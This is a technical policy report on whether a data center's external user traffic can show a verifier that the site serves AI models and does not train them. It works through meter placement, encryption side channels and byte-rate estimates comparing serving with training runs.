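# External user traffic as evidence that a data center is serving AI models

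## Why a data center's outside traffic might reveal its work

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips. Its operator, a company or a state, can use them mainly to train AI models or to serve them, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. Some proposed international agreements treat training and serving differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal under which states would monitor, restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of computing. Inference, which includes serving as well as running a trained model without outside users, would stay legal. The operator of a large site might then declare that it only serves customers, and an outside party, the verifier, would have to check whether that is true.

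The same chips can train AI models and serve them to users, so inspecting the chips does not show which job a data center is doing. Both jobs also consist of the same basic arithmetic, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat as the core of the difficulty. Reading the code would answer the question, but code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) are closely guarded, and Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures states will guard them as they guard the location of nuclear weapons. Users' conversations are private as well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore limit their survey to methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. Counting the bytes that enter and leave a site is about as unintrusive as a measurement can be, because it doesn't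 require reading any messages.

### Two kinds of work and two networks

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, units that average about four bytes of English and are often a word or part of one. During training, the chips run the model over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and compute the small change to each weight that would reduce the error. Together, these changes form the gradient. The chips apply it and move on to the next portion of text. A large training run repeats this step many times.

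Operators of large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. The groups have to combine their gradients before the next step, or their copies would no longer match. Scher and Thiergart estimate the volume of this traffic from the published training details of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient value, each group of 128 chips has to send about 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds.

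A model serves a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the user's whole input and stores intermediate results for later use. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, each token depending on those before it. Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, while memory speed limits decode. Chips that together hold one large model exchange a lot of data during both stages. But each user's request is independent of the others, so groups of chips serving different users, unlike groups training a model together, have no gradients to share and little reason to exchange data.

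All this data moves over two networks, which Cankaya describes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026. One carries external, or north-south, traffic, which is data crossing the boundary of the site in either direction. It includes users' requests and the answers to them, diagnostics and administrators' logins. The other carries internal, or east-west, traffic among the chips and between them and the site's storage. This division is a simplification, because some sites run separate equipment for the links between chips, the links to storage and the outward connection, while others let storage and outward traffic share switches.

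External traffic is appealing as evidence partly because it is cheaper to monitor than internal traffic. However complex the internal network is, all outbound traffic leaves over a few fiber links at the edge of the building. Cankaya estimates that taps on those links (devices that copy passing traffic for inspection) would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for optical taps on the internal network. A device that only counted bytes should cost no more than a full tap.

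### From users to evidence

Nearly all users of a commercial AI service are outside the data center, so requests arrive and answers leave over its external network for as long as the service runs. For training, the operator copies the data to the site before or during the run, a process called staging. The chips then read it from local storage and exchange large volumes of gradients over the internal network. The finished weights may leave the site once, at the end. Heavy, sustained traffic in both directions would therefore be expected at a site that serves models, but odd at one that only trains them. Because larger sites have more traffic of every kind, a verifier might also divide external bytes by internal bytes over the same period. A low ratio would hint at training.

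External traffic can rule out large-scale serving to outside customers more reliably than it can confirm it. If a verifier watching every link sees hardly any external traffic at a busy site, it can conclude with some confidence that the site is not serving many outside customers, because serving them requires sending them responses. The site may still not be training, since its operator could be running a model for its own purposes. Heavy traffic is weaker evidence that the site is serving, because an operator can always send data that no service needs, and an operator hiding a training run behind a claim to serve has the strongest reason to do so.

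Even if all the traffic is genuine, it can support any of three claims that are easy to confuse: that the data center does some serving, that it mostly does serving, and that it does no training.

To show that a site does some serving, the verifier only needs to know that real requests arrive and real answers leave. If a site had 10,000 chips and 500 of them ran a popular chatbot, its external traffic would be steady and run both ways, perhaps rising and falling with the users' day. That traffic would be evidence that the site runs a service, but the other 9,500 chips could be doing anything.

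To check a claim that a data center mostly serves AI models, the verifier has to convert bytes of traffic into tokens and tokens into computing, then compare the result with what all the site's chips could have done in the same period. Checking whether declared work adds up to the available computing is called compute accounting. Traffic alone cannot determine how much computing was used, because a large model uses far more computing than a small one for the same number of bytes of text.

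The claim that would usually matter most for an agreement is that a site does not train models, and this is the hardest claim to establish from traffic because a site can mostly serve users and still train with its remaining chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. By that estimate, a site with 600,000 such chips could use nine tenths of them to serve real customers and still reach the threshold in three months with the rest. The remaining tenth would matter much less at a site with 20,000 chips, unless the operator pooled it with spare chips at other sites, a possibility that worries Scher and Thiergart.

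Scher and Thiergart distinguish methods that support an affirmative claim, that the chips were doing some particular permitted thing, from methods that support a negative one, that the chips could not have been part of a large training run. Evidence of user traffic supports the affirmative claim. To establish the negative claim from it, an operator has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart say is often non-trivial.

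*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance as models gain more from computing done while they answer and as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller data set) grows more powerful. A verifier could then classify a site correctly and still miss the activity that the agreement was meant to limit.

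### How the idea developed

Heim and colleagues described an early version of the idea, in a more cooperative setting than a treaty. They asked what cloud companies, which rent computing to AI developers, could tell a regulator about their customers without looking at code or data. One task they considered was workload classification, which means sorting a customer's work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) or deployment. The simplest method uses only the details of the customer's order. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run, and the length of the rental shows whether such a run was possible.

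To sort workloads more finely, Heim and colleagues listed features they expected of the largest training runs in 2024, including the number of chips, a fairly constant rate of use, characteristic patterns of communication within and between machines, and "limited outbound/inbound communication to external networks" during the run. The external-traffic argument is more dependable in this last form, where little outside traffic suggests that a data center is doing something other than serving customers. They mention it as one clue among several and did not measure how well it works.

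They also describe what providers already collect and how a customer might alter it. Bills record the hardware a customer orders and the hours of use, which would be very difficult or impossible to disguise. Providers also hold names, addresses and other identity data, but customers can fake much of that. To keep their equipment working, providers record power use and the traffic between machines, and some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer could change a workload to distort these readings, but would probably lose some performance. Providers normally can't inspect code, training data or settings.

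Heim and colleagues' detailed list of observable attributes includes traffic between and within servers, but not traffic with users. Elsewhere they note that providers meter data going into and out of a cluster and sometimes charge for it, and that its volume and timing can help show whether outside machines took part in a training run or a deployment. They also name interference with outside traffic as one way for a customer to hide training, along with unusual number formats and deliberately inefficient algorithms. They argue that disguise generally reduces efficiency, and that the loss may be prohibitive on a run worth tens of millions of dollars. This argument is convincing when the customer has to slow down the chips, but less so when the customer only has to add traffic to the outward-facing network, which a training run leaves mostly idle.

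Heim and colleagues were cautious about classifying workloads in general. Other researchers had distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but they tested mostly on examples they had run themselves, on a small range of hardware, and even a 5% error rate might be too high when a result could lead to a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest a modest process in which the customer declares what the chips are for, an automatic classifier checks the declaration, and people review the doubtful cases. This process also depends on the provider and the customer being separate parties. Where one company is both, they write, the incentives to collude on false reporting are unusually strong. Under an international agreement, the operator would often own the site, run the meters and make the claim being checked, so a verifier could not accept the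 operator's own traffic records without further checks.

Scher and Thiergart considered states as the adversaries and were more skeptical. They argue that many high-level signals look easy to fake, for instance by making training 20% slower so that it resembles inference, a slowdown a state could tolerate. One remedy they propose is to let an inspector review the code for a limited time while recording power draw, network activity and similar readings, and afterwards check only that the readings stay close to that baseline. They favor limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips, or pods, so that text fits through but gradients do not. This limit applies to all traffic entering or leaving a pod, including data bound for other pods in the same building. They calculate the limit to leave room for user traffic, but do not use that traffic as evidence that users exist.

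Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one of which is network taps inside the data center. The taps would sample data passing between chips, servers or racks, and a verifier would compare the samples with the operator's account of the work. Baker and colleagues consider taps farther from the chips easier to install but less informative. By that reasoning, a meter at the edge of the site would be the easiest to install and the least informative.

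Most of the 2026 experiments used signals other than network traffic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern of training steps in a facility's power draw. On simulated data, they detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator was not trying to hide them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces with a probe on working chips and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used readings from the chips themselves, and its test set included 59 disguised training workloads. None of the three used traffic across a site's boundary, so their accuracy figures don't show how well such traffic would identify a site's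 work.

User traffic is not prominent in proposals for agreements either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into categories. Five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency and four include monitoring devices outside the chips, but evidence from user traffic has no category of its own.

The proposals that do look at the outside connection would use it for more than counting bytes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps that would gather evidence of what ran on the operator's hardware and pass the verifier only signed fingerprints of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a device that all external traffic would pass through,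 designed for sites that serve language models to outside customers. The device is meant to keep an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap in this position does not directly prevent the work itself, so a training run could still go ahead as long as its results stayed inside.

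## What a meter at the boundary can see

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the text passes through a series of machines, often in several cities, before it reaches an AI chip. A meter would give a different reading at each one, because the sender's address, the volume of data and whether the text can be read all change along the way.

### From a phone to an AI chip and back

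*A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026), a white paper from the network equipment maker Cisco, follows such a request step by step. The app first assembles the request, which may include hidden instructions from the developer and earlier conversation as well as the user's words. The phone encrypts the request with TLS, the web's standard encryption, and sends it through the user's internet provider to an edge server, a machine fairly close to the user that often belongs to a separate company such as Cloudflare or Akamai. There, or a little further on, a gateway checks the customer's credentials, turns away customers who have exceeded their limits, and logs the request. A model router then chooses the model, the region and the group of machines that will answer.

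A gateway is a machine where users' connections end and which forwards their requests over new connections. It can be at the edge, at the AI site or both. Encryption ends where the connection ends, so the company that runs an edge gateway can read the request there before encrypting it again for the next connection.

That leg runs over a long-distance network, often the AI company's own backbone. Cankaya and colleagues draw the boundary of the data center at the router that joins it to this network. Packets reach the router encrypted, because modern companies also encrypt traffic between their own sites. A front-end gateway inside the building decrypts them, and the request usually travels the rest of the way unencrypted. A load balancer, which spreads work over many machines, passes the request to one of the AI servers.

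An ordinary processor in that server splits the text into tokens, and a scheduler groups the request with others so the chips can process them together. If the server is full or does not hold the right model, it may forward the request to another server. Prefill and decode begin after these steps. Any exchange between chips then runs over the internal network, using protocols that bypass ordinary internet software. The answer returns along the same path, and a streaming service sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it.

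| Position of the meter | Who could place it | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's internet provider | The provider, or a state with authority over it | The user's address, the edge server's address, packet sizes and times | Which data center did the computing |
| Edge server | The edge company or the AI company | Every user's connection, and the text if encryption ends there | What happens to the request afterwards |
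| Company backbone | The company that owns it | Traffic between the company's sites | Individual users, in most cases |
| Site router | The operator, or an inspector with access to the building | All bytes in and out on the links it serves, as ciphertext | The text, and the users' addresses if they connected elsewhere |
| Between site gateway and load balancer | The operator, or an inspector the operator admits | Readable requests and answers, unless internal links are encrypted too | Traffic that enters or leaves by another route |
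| AI server | The operator, or an inspector the operator admits | The requests this server handles | The rest of the site |

An internet provider could confirm that many people use a company's chatbot, but it could not tell which building handles their requests. An inspector at the site router would know the building but could not confirm that the traffic comes from people using the chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI software on their staff's computers, faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because each vantage point covers only part of the path between the software and its model.

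### How placement changes the reading

When users connect to an edge site elsewhere, a verifier can measure how much data crosses the AI site's boundary, but the addresses don't show whether an outside user sent it. Traffic from the edge site reaches the AI site over the company's backbone, and the addresses on it may all belong to the company. The same is true of traffic from the company's peering sites, where its network joins those of other companies, though Cankaya and colleagues count even these sites as part of the outside world. A teacher's question, a test query from the company's own staff and a large file from one of its storage sites could all arrive from the same address. If users connected straight to the AI site, its router would record many addresses across many networks, and a verifier could treat that variety as a sign of a public service.

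Gateways also commonly send many users' requests over a modest number of long-lived connections to the servers behind them, so a million users might appear at the AI site as a few hundred connections that last for hours. This hides clues about users' software too. *Detecting Shadow AI* mentions JA3 and JA4, which identify the program that opened an encrypted connection from the details of its opening message. Behind a gateway, they would identify the gateway's software. These are ordinary engineering practices, but they also help an operator who wants to relay traffic deceptively.

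The volume of traffic at the AI site can differ greatly from the volume at the user's phone. Suppose a user in a long conversation sends a 200-byte sentence, and the chatbot's servers, located elsewhere, attach 20,000 bytes of earlier messages before forwarding the request. The AI site's meter would then record about a hundred times as much inbound text as the phone sent. Other traffic never reaches the site, because an edge server can deliver the app's pictures and program code by itself, and an edge gateway can refuse a request. If the gateway that refuses the request is inside the site instead, the site router still counts the bytes, although no AI chip processed them.

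Forwarding requests between sites also distorts the measurements. Cisco describes model routers that choose among regions and switch to another model or provider when one fails. If a router at one site forwards a request to a second site, the first site's meter counts both the request and the answer twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, even though the chips that did the work are at the second site.

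One campus may also hold storage, ordinary cloud services and AI chips behind the same outside links. Suppose its storage and web services together send 400 gigabits per second while its chatbot sends one. If the chatbot shut down completely, the total would drop by a quarter of one percent. Nobody would notice that among the normal fluctuations, so even a perfectly accurate meter at the site router would be of little use for detecting the chatbot.

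The verifier could move the meter inward, to the links that serve only the AI halls. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps could go at any level between the edge routers and the computing machines, and that large sites would probably have to spread the processing over many devices, perhaps one for each pod of thousands of chips. But a storage building next door would then be outside the boundary, and training data that the chips read from it would count as external traffic instead of internal. A site could therefore show heavy external traffic during training without any change in what its machines do, so a reading means little unless the verifier also knows which machines are inside the boundary.

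### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides a message's content but barely disguises its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025). A meter can also record each packet's direction and time. Unless the company wraps all its traffic in one encrypted tunnel, the meter can also distinguish individual connections and see their addresses and when each one starts and ends.

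The instrument determines how much of this a verifier obtains. A byte counter keeps running totals of data in and data out. A flow recorder keeps an entry for each connection, with its endpoints, duration and volume. A packet recorder notes the size and time of every packet, which takes much more work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a link of 100 gigabits per second, a typical size at the edge of a data center, can carry about 625,000 small streaming packets every 10 milliseconds.

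A verifier with a packet recorder could look for requests followed by answers. For *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI models to simulate their traffic. Their equipment included a small server that ran a model without encryption, which let them see what each packet was for. A single exchange had four stages: the two machines set up the connection, the user's machine uploaded the prompt, almost nothing moved while the model worked, and then the response arrived. Encrypted traffic from commercial services had the same structure.

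If a message arrives on a connection and, after a pause, a longer flow goes out on the same connection, this suggests that the machine answers requests. It could be serving an AI model, but it could also be a database or a search engine. The pattern is much harder to find when a gateway shares one connection among thousands of users, because their requests and answers overlap. The verifier might then have to use a cruder test, such as checking whether outbound volume rises shortly after inbound volume does.

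Daily and weekly cycles are easier to record, because a byte counter is enough. A chatbot whose users live in one region should get less traffic while they sleep, and a service for offices should get less at weekends. But a flat reading would not prove that a site has no users, because its customers might be spread over the world or run automated jobs overnight, and a router that moves requests between regions could keep the site evenly busy. Nguyen and colleagues sent their prompts by script without reproducing the pauses of human users, so their recordings can't show how strong the cycle is at a real site.

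### Token streams and bulk copies

At the boundary, a streamed answer should contrast most sharply with a bulk copy, such as one an operator would use to stage training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' recordings, streamed text arrived in small bursts with a median gap of 10 milliseconds. The gaps between the larger bursts had much the same distribution over cable, Wi-Fi and 5G, so the timing came from the service rather than the user's connection. A file download moved data very quickly and at a nearly constant rate, with very little traffic in the other direction.

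Packet size also differs. A bulk copy generally fills each packet to the network's limit, commonly 1,500 bytes, while Cankaya and colleagues put a streaming packet at roughly 200 bytes. A verifier might not need a full packet recorder to detect this difference, because network equipment commonly counts both packets and bytes, and dividing bytes by packets gives the average size. Many small outgoing packets would be consistent with a streaming service, and a long run of full incoming packets would be consistent with a bulk copy.

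But many honest services would fail such a simple test. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how many tokens 28 commercial models sent at a time. Most sent one, but Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku six and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly 18. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55, or roughly 250 characters. A service can also hold back an answer until it is complete, and Nguyen and colleagues found that text delivered this way looks much like a file download. A picture that a user uploads for the model to examine looks like one too. When an image generator sent unfinished versions of a picture as it worked, the versions arrived at intervals similar to those of buffered video.

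AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, mix these patterns. Nguyen and colleagues gave a coding agent one human instruction and recorded its traffic for 15 minutes, during which it sent 24 prompts. The traffic included regular back-and-forth exchanges, stretches that resembled file downloads, and very irregular bursts towards the end. One recording can't represent agents in general, but it shows that a single serving session can produce both types of traffic.

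*What Network Data Can and Can’t Tell Us About AI Infrastructure* describes bulk traffic that Backblaze, a data storage company, recorded between its own systems and "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. In the last quarter of 2025, this traffic was concentrated on a relatively small number of endpoints, with very large, long transfers that network engineers call elephant flows. Fewer connections carried a much larger share of the data than in ordinary internet traffic.

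That is roughly how traffic should look when data is being staged for a training run, and it is quite unlike the traffic from many people chatting. But Backblaze measures traffic at the storage end, which doesn't include the conversations users have with models at the same neoclouds, so the concentration partly reflects which links Backblaze can observe. Its customers also use neoclouds for inference, and a serving site may need large files too, such as the weights of a new model. Backblaze warns that one quarter of data isn't enough to distinguish lasting patterns from short-term experiments, and that traffic may cluster in certain regions simply because chips were available there.

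According to *Inference Requirements*, a design guide from Juniper, another equipment maker, network designers already expect serving and training to put load on different networks, but the guide gives no measurements.

### How much goes in and how much comes out

A simple byte counter can distinguish uploads from downloads, and there are some figures for both in AI traffic on mobile networks. Ericsson's *GenAI's impact on network data traffic today* (2025) examined 21 AI apps on a single operator's network over one week in April 2025. Uploads made up 26% of the apps' traffic, compared with about 10% in most mobile networks. The share was 29% for ChatGPT and around half for DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot, but only 1% for Invideo AI, which generates and edits video.

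Ericsson repeated the exercise with 29 apps in the autumn of 2026. According to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026), the upload share had risen to 30%, and ChatGPT's to 35%. AI apps still accounted for only 0.31% of the network's data, up from 0.06% about 18 months earlier. infoWire.pl's *Raport Ericsson Mobility* (2026), a press release from Ericsson's Polish branch, gives the same growth figures.

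A user's upload is inbound traffic for the site that answers. If the 2026 proportions held at an AI site's boundary, about 2.3 bytes would leave for every byte that entered, but there is little reason to expect them to hold there. Ericsson measured phone traffic and counted only what it could clearly attribute to the chosen apps, which leaves out AI features inside other apps. Its figures would also include pictures and program code that came from an edge server, but not the conversation history that a company adds after the request has left the phone.

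Even when measured at the user's end, serving traffic has no fixed ratio of downloads to uploads. Nguyen and colleagues divided their sessions into one-second windows and found download shares anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and the stage of the exchange. Users who submit photographs and get back a line of text send much more than they receive. A site that mainly handled such requests would take in more data than it sent out, and so would a site copying in a training set. A verifier who had only the inbound and outbound totals could not tell the two sites apart.

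### Recognizing AI traffic without reading it

Packet sizes and times reveal far more than totals. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations on a particular subject without breaking the encryption. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each version to each of 28 models about 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times. They scored the classifiers on how many of the target conversations they found and how few false alarms they raised, with 100% being perfect. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and the lowest result for any model was 71%.

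In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model had produced an answer. They ran ten models of about 3 to 15 billion weights on their own server and gave each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, producing 60,000 recordings. In the main test, their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

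Pouryousef and colleagues also measured how much each type of information contributed. In this comparison, all the measurements together gave 95.7%, the pattern of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction) gave 94.2% by itself, and volume and direction alone gave 30.2%. A byte counter would therefore lose most of the information that made these models recognizable. Totals may work better for telling a streamed answer from a bulk copy, which should be easier than telling one small model from another, but the researchers did not test this.

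Neither experiment closely resembles the verifier's situation. Every recording contained a language model answering a request, so the classifiers never had to separate such answers from backups, video or training data. Pouryousef and colleagues also had their classifier choose from a known list of models, but an operator could be running one that no verifier has ever recorded. Accuracy was still 92% with 20 candidates instead of ten, but it fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when they added instructions around the prompts.

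Both teams also worked with one conversation at a time. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic at the machine that sent the questions, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could already tell where each exchange began and ended. At a busy site, hundreds of thousands of packets from other conversations could pass in the 10 milliseconds between two bursts of one answer. A recorder could separate the conversations if each had its own connection, but if a gateway had merged them, the timing of the bursts in any single answer might be impossible to recover.

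Recording traffic in this much detail would also sacrifice privacy, one of the method's main attractions. A verifier who knew the size and time of every packet could often infer what people were discussing. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites earlier work in which Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of encrypted tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Operators and their customers would have good reason to object to this record, even if the verifier promised never to decrypt a message.

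AI companies have begun to protect their users against this kind of analysis, in ways that also affect what a verifier can measure. After McDonald and Bar Or warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft started adding random amounts of filler to each piece of a streamed answer. In one test this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most of the models tested, though not for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or also simulated adding dummy packets among the real ones, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic. If an honest operator adopted that defense, a verifier who did not know about it would overestimate how much text the site was serving.

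## How many bytes serving and training exchange with the outside

For text, a site that serves a model usually exchanges far more data with the outside than a site that trains one. But the margin can be several hundredfold or disappear, depending mainly on how the service packages its answers, how fast the chips run and what the training data consist of.

For a text service, the outgoing traffic is the product of three numbers:

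bytes per second = chips × output tokens per second per chip × bytes per token

An inspector can count the chips, but bytes per token and tokens per second are much harder to determine, because the first can differ fiftyfold between honest services and the second by even more.

### Bytes per token

The figure of about four bytes per token holds for recent models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on those models, gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. If a service sent each answer as plain text in one piece, it would send little beyond the text itself.

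Streaming adds a lot of data to an answer because many services send each token in its own message in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each message also includes an ID, the message type, the time, the model's name and several fields that are often empty, so a five-letter word can take about 200 characters to send. Most of these characters repeat from one message to the next. For example, OpenAI's *Streaming events* specifies that every message in an answer has the same ID.

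Cankaya and colleagues use this packaging to estimate a large site's traffic. They assume 100,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with each token sent in its own 200-byte message. The site would then send 200 million tokens, or about 40 gigabytes, every second, which would fill a little over three 100-gigabit links.

This figure is meant as an upper bound on the data the device might have to handle, so it deliberately assumes the least efficient packaging. A verifier deciding whether traffic is suspiciously low needs a lower bound on what an honest service might send.

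A service can send far fewer bytes per token by putting several tokens in each message. If a message holds *k* tokens, each token takes roughly 4 + 200/*k* bytes. That is 44 bytes with five tokens per message, 24 with ten and less than 8 with 55, the largest group that McDonald and Bar Or estimated for a commercial model.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message to protect privacy. Their device would give the verifier only a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code computed from the data. If a fingerprint covered a single token, the verifier could identify that token by computing the codes for all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and finding the match. With ten tokens per message, the same 100,000 chips would send about 5 gigabytes per second instead of 40.

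The 200 bytes don't include the headers that networks add to every packet or OpenAI's random filler, both of which raise the total. Customers can turn off the filler to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Compression lowers the total and should be effective on such repetitive messages. If a gateway in another city does the packaging, the AI site may send that gateway only the bare text, in which case a meter at the site would record about a fiftieth of what reaches the users.

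### The same chips, serving and training

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips and documented the run unusually well. The model is old by 2026 standards, but its run allows a comparison of serving and training on the same number of chips.

Suppose first that each chip served a model at 2,000 tokens per second. Together the chips would produce about 33 million tokens per second. The site would send 0.13 gigabytes per second at 4 bytes per token, or 6.6 gigabytes per second at 200 bytes per token.

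Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, or about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token. The run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and each chip performed about 400 trillion per second. Dividing the total by the chips' combined rate gives 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days of uninterrupted work. Averaged over that time, the 62 terabytes come to about 11 megabytes per second. Serving therefore exchanges about 12 times as many bytes per second as training if it sends plain text, and about 600 times as many if it sends one token per message.

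A second pass through the training text adds no external traffic if the chips read it from local storage. The finished weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them out once adds little more than 1%. Checkpoints, the copies of a run's state that let it resume after a failure, normally stay in the site's own storage, but they could add more if the operator backed them up elsewhere. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts them at between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per chip. At the top of that range, one checkpoint from 16,384 chips would be about as large as the entire training text.

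The factor of 12 should be read with some caution because it compares different models. Llama 3 405B, which uses all of its weights for each token, processed about 164 tokens per second per chip during its training run. The serving figure of 2,000 comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing as running the same model on it. If both activities used the chips equally well, serving would exchange about three times as many bytes as training with plain text, and about 150 times as many with one token per message. These ratios could be smaller still, because memory speed limits the chips during decode.

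Smaller models also process their training data faster. At the same chip speed, a model with 8 billion weights would process about 50 times as many tokens per second as Llama 3 405B, or 0.55 gigabytes per second on 16,384 chips. That is four times the plain-text serving figure above. At that rate, the 62 terabytes of training data would last little more than a day.

### How fast chips serve in 2026

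The figure of 2,000 tokens per second per chip was reasonable in early 2025 for servers that did only decode. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 tokens per second for such servers with eight H800 chips each, or 1,850 per chip. But a service also needs chips for prefill. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's totals for one day in February 2025, when an average of 1,814 chips took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. This is about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, roughly half the assumed rate. DeepSeek also moved some chips to research and training at night, when demand was low, so even a genuine serving cluster may do other work for part of the day.

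Newer chips are much faster. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 2026 results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. MLPerf's server test for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, requires a system to begin each answer within two seconds and then produce a token at least every 80 milliseconds. In this test, each chip in the GB300 systems produced about 7,000 tokens per second, and each preview chip from the next generation, Vera Rubin, produced about 16,300.

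Other tests give far lower numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis measures chips with an 8,000-token input and a 1,000-token answer, delivered to each user at 50 tokens per second. Under those conditions, its *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 tokens per second for a B300 chip, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 for the older H100. Both rates include the input, so only about a ninth of the tokens are output. The table applies each rate to a site with 16,384 chips, where staging the Llama 3 text averaged 11 megabytes per second.

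| Chips and conditions | Output tokens per second per chip | Sent at 4 bytes per token | Sent at 200 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 50 tokens per second to each user | 8 | 0.5 MB/s | 27 MB/s |
| B300, 50 tokens per second to each user | 198 | 13 MB/s | 650 MB/s |
| H800, DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | 1,070 | 70 MB/s | 3,500 MB/s |
| Hopper, assumed by Cankaya and colleagues | 2,000 | 130 MB/s | 6,600 MB/s |
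| GB300, MLPerf server test, 2026 | 7,000 | 460 MB/s | 23,000 MB/s |
| Vera Rubin preview, MLPerf server test, 2026 | 16,300 | 1,070 MB/s | 53,500 MB/s |

The order reverses in the first row, where a site full of H100s serving this model quickly would send only half a megabyte of plain text per second. Even with the incoming prompts added, about 4 megabytes per second, the total is less than half the average for staging. This case is unfavorable because the H100 is poorly suited to serving so large a model at that speed, and its best result in any configuration was 1,376 tokens per second. But an honest operator with older chips might run them this way.

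The spread comes largely from how many requests the chips process together. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next one. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. An operator who switched from a cheap service to a premium fast one could therefore reduce a site's traffic about thirtyfold while keeping every chip busy.

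Any table of expected traffic would also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported 2,907 tokens per second for each Blackwell Ultra chip, the type in GB300 systems, in the DeepSeek-R1 server test. The 2026 figure is more than twice that. Faster chips shorten training runs too, which raises the average rate of staging. Comparing Vera Rubin's serving speed with an H100's training speed would therefore exaggerate serving's lead over training.

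### When the training data outweigh the service

The break-even point is the data set size at which staging would average the same rate as serving. It equals the serving rate multiplied by the length of the training run. For the 16,384 chips at 2,000 tokens per second each, 67 days of serving would send about 0.8 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) at 4 bytes per token, and about 38 petabytes at 200. The break-even size doesn't depend on the number of chips, because twice as many would send twice as much each second but finish the same training run in half the time.

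A text data set is unlikely to get that large. Even the lower threshold corresponds to about 190 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as Meta used. An operator who copied raw web pages to the site and filtered them there would come closer to the threshold, because the transfer would include the discarded text. If the filter kept only a tenth of the text, 62 terabytes of training text would require 620 terabytes of transfers.

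Video training data could reach both thresholds. At 5 megabits per second, a moderate rate for high-definition video, an hour takes up 2.25 gigabytes. About 340,000 hours would match the traffic of the plain-text service, and about 17 million hours would match that of the service that sends one token per message. A training site could store this much video, since the system that Meta built for training Llama 3 held 240 petabytes, more than six times the upper threshold. The operator could reduce the transfer by lowering the resolution or by converting the video to a more compact form at another site first.

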